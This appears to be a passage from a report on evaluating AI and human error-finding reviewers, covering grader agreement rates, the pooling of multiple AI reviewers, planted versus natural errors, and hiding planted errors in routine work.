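If Litvak's grader made mistakes at these rates, a measured hit rate of 71% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%, and a measured 30% to about 32%, so the gap between the best and worst systems would have looked smaller than it was. This correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on every reviewer's work. If the grader and one of the reviewers come from the same company, the organiser should check a sample for each reviewer separately.

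A high agreement rate can be misleading when most of the criticisms being graded are correct, because a grader that approved everything would also agree with people most of the time. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist 87.9% of the time about whether a criticism was correct, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other, but most of those criticisms were correct. The sample that people check should therefore include plenty of flags they have already judged wrong.

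### Pooling several AI reviewers

Pooling reviewers, so that an error counts as found if any of them found it, can only raise the hit rate, but it also raises false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues describe an AI that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the one critical error. After ten readings, a person has about 100 possible problems to check. If the readings are independent, there is still a 35% chance that the critical error is not among them.

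In Wu's study, going from four AI reviewers to ten raised the share of human comments matched from 72% to 85%. The number of comments per paper rose from 38 to 94, and the number that no human had made rose from 9 to 29. Since each paper had about 34 human comments, the six extra reviewers matched only four or five more of them per paper while adding 56 comments to read. In Litvak's results, the 11 systems reported 3,641 findings in total, or about 364 per paper, before anyone removed duplicates.

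Merging duplicates and sorting the rest makes a pool easier to use. Wu's program grouped the 94 comments into about 29 clusters and ranked them by how many reviewers agreed and how serious they thought the problem was. Half of the human concerns the AI had caught were in the top six clusters. But this ranking favours what many reviewers noticed, so a fact that only one reviewer knows will tend to rank low. A team that uses it should also look at serious findings from a single reviewer.

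Combining different models can find errors that repeating one model misses. Repetition did help o3, which found 37.8% of SPOT errors in four attempts, up from 18.4% in one, because it found different errors each time. But when Litvak ran current general-purpose models three times, the repeats found no additional errors. Newer models may be more consistent, though Litvak tried only one setting for randomness. Together, those models found 91 errors, compared with 71 for the best single model, and the two commercial tools added two more.

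AI reviewers also repeat one another more than people do. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AIs and 3% of pairs from two people. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviewers' lists. If two reviewers share one point, that is one matching pair in 16 when each lists four points, but one in 81 when each lists nine. Allowing for this reduces the gap from about sevenfold to roughly threefold. One AI matched about 27% of a person's points and a second person matched about 26%, so the first AI on a human panel adds about as much variety as another person. Later AIs will probably add less, since three AIs together matched only 46% of a person's points.

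### Planted errors and natural ones

A hit rate on planted errors predicts performance on real work only if the planted errors resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. But that natural sample leaves out every bug that nobody noticed, so the comparison doesn't show that natural bugs are easy to find. SPOT has the same limitation, because it contains only errors that someone found and the paper's authors admitted.

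The overall hit rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. The AAAI-26 system caught 76% of planted errors in a paper's correctness but 45% of those about its significance. With four correctness errors for every significance error, its combined hit rate on these two kinds would be 70%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 51%. Litvak spread the errors evenly over many kinds and notes that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. A software team, by contrast, can take the proportions from its own record of past faults. It should still report the hit rate for each kind, so that readers can apply their own mix.

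An alteration can also leave traces unrelated to the error, such as a change in writing style. To check for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained models to guess which programs contained a planted bug, and small models struggled. A team that cannot train such models can ask a colleague to skim the items and pick out the altered ones. If the colleague does much better than chance, the reviewers may be noticing the traces rather than the errors.

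Reviewers who expect errors are likely to look harder. Ebadian and colleagues showed models two versions of an experiment, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. On 896 of the harder pairs, models chose better when told that one version contained a flaw, and better still when also told what kind. Without a second version to compare, all the models did worse, by 4 to 19 points. The experiment tested only models, but a person who finds a fault in three of every five changes will probably also read the next one more carefully.

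The remedy is to hide the test in normal work. The organiser tells the team that some changes will contain planted errors, without saying when, and adds only a few each week so that faulty changes remain uncommon. Planting 240 errors at five a week takes almost a year, but the results then reflect how the team reviews on an ordinary day. Each planted change also needs a block that stops it from going live if everyone approves it.
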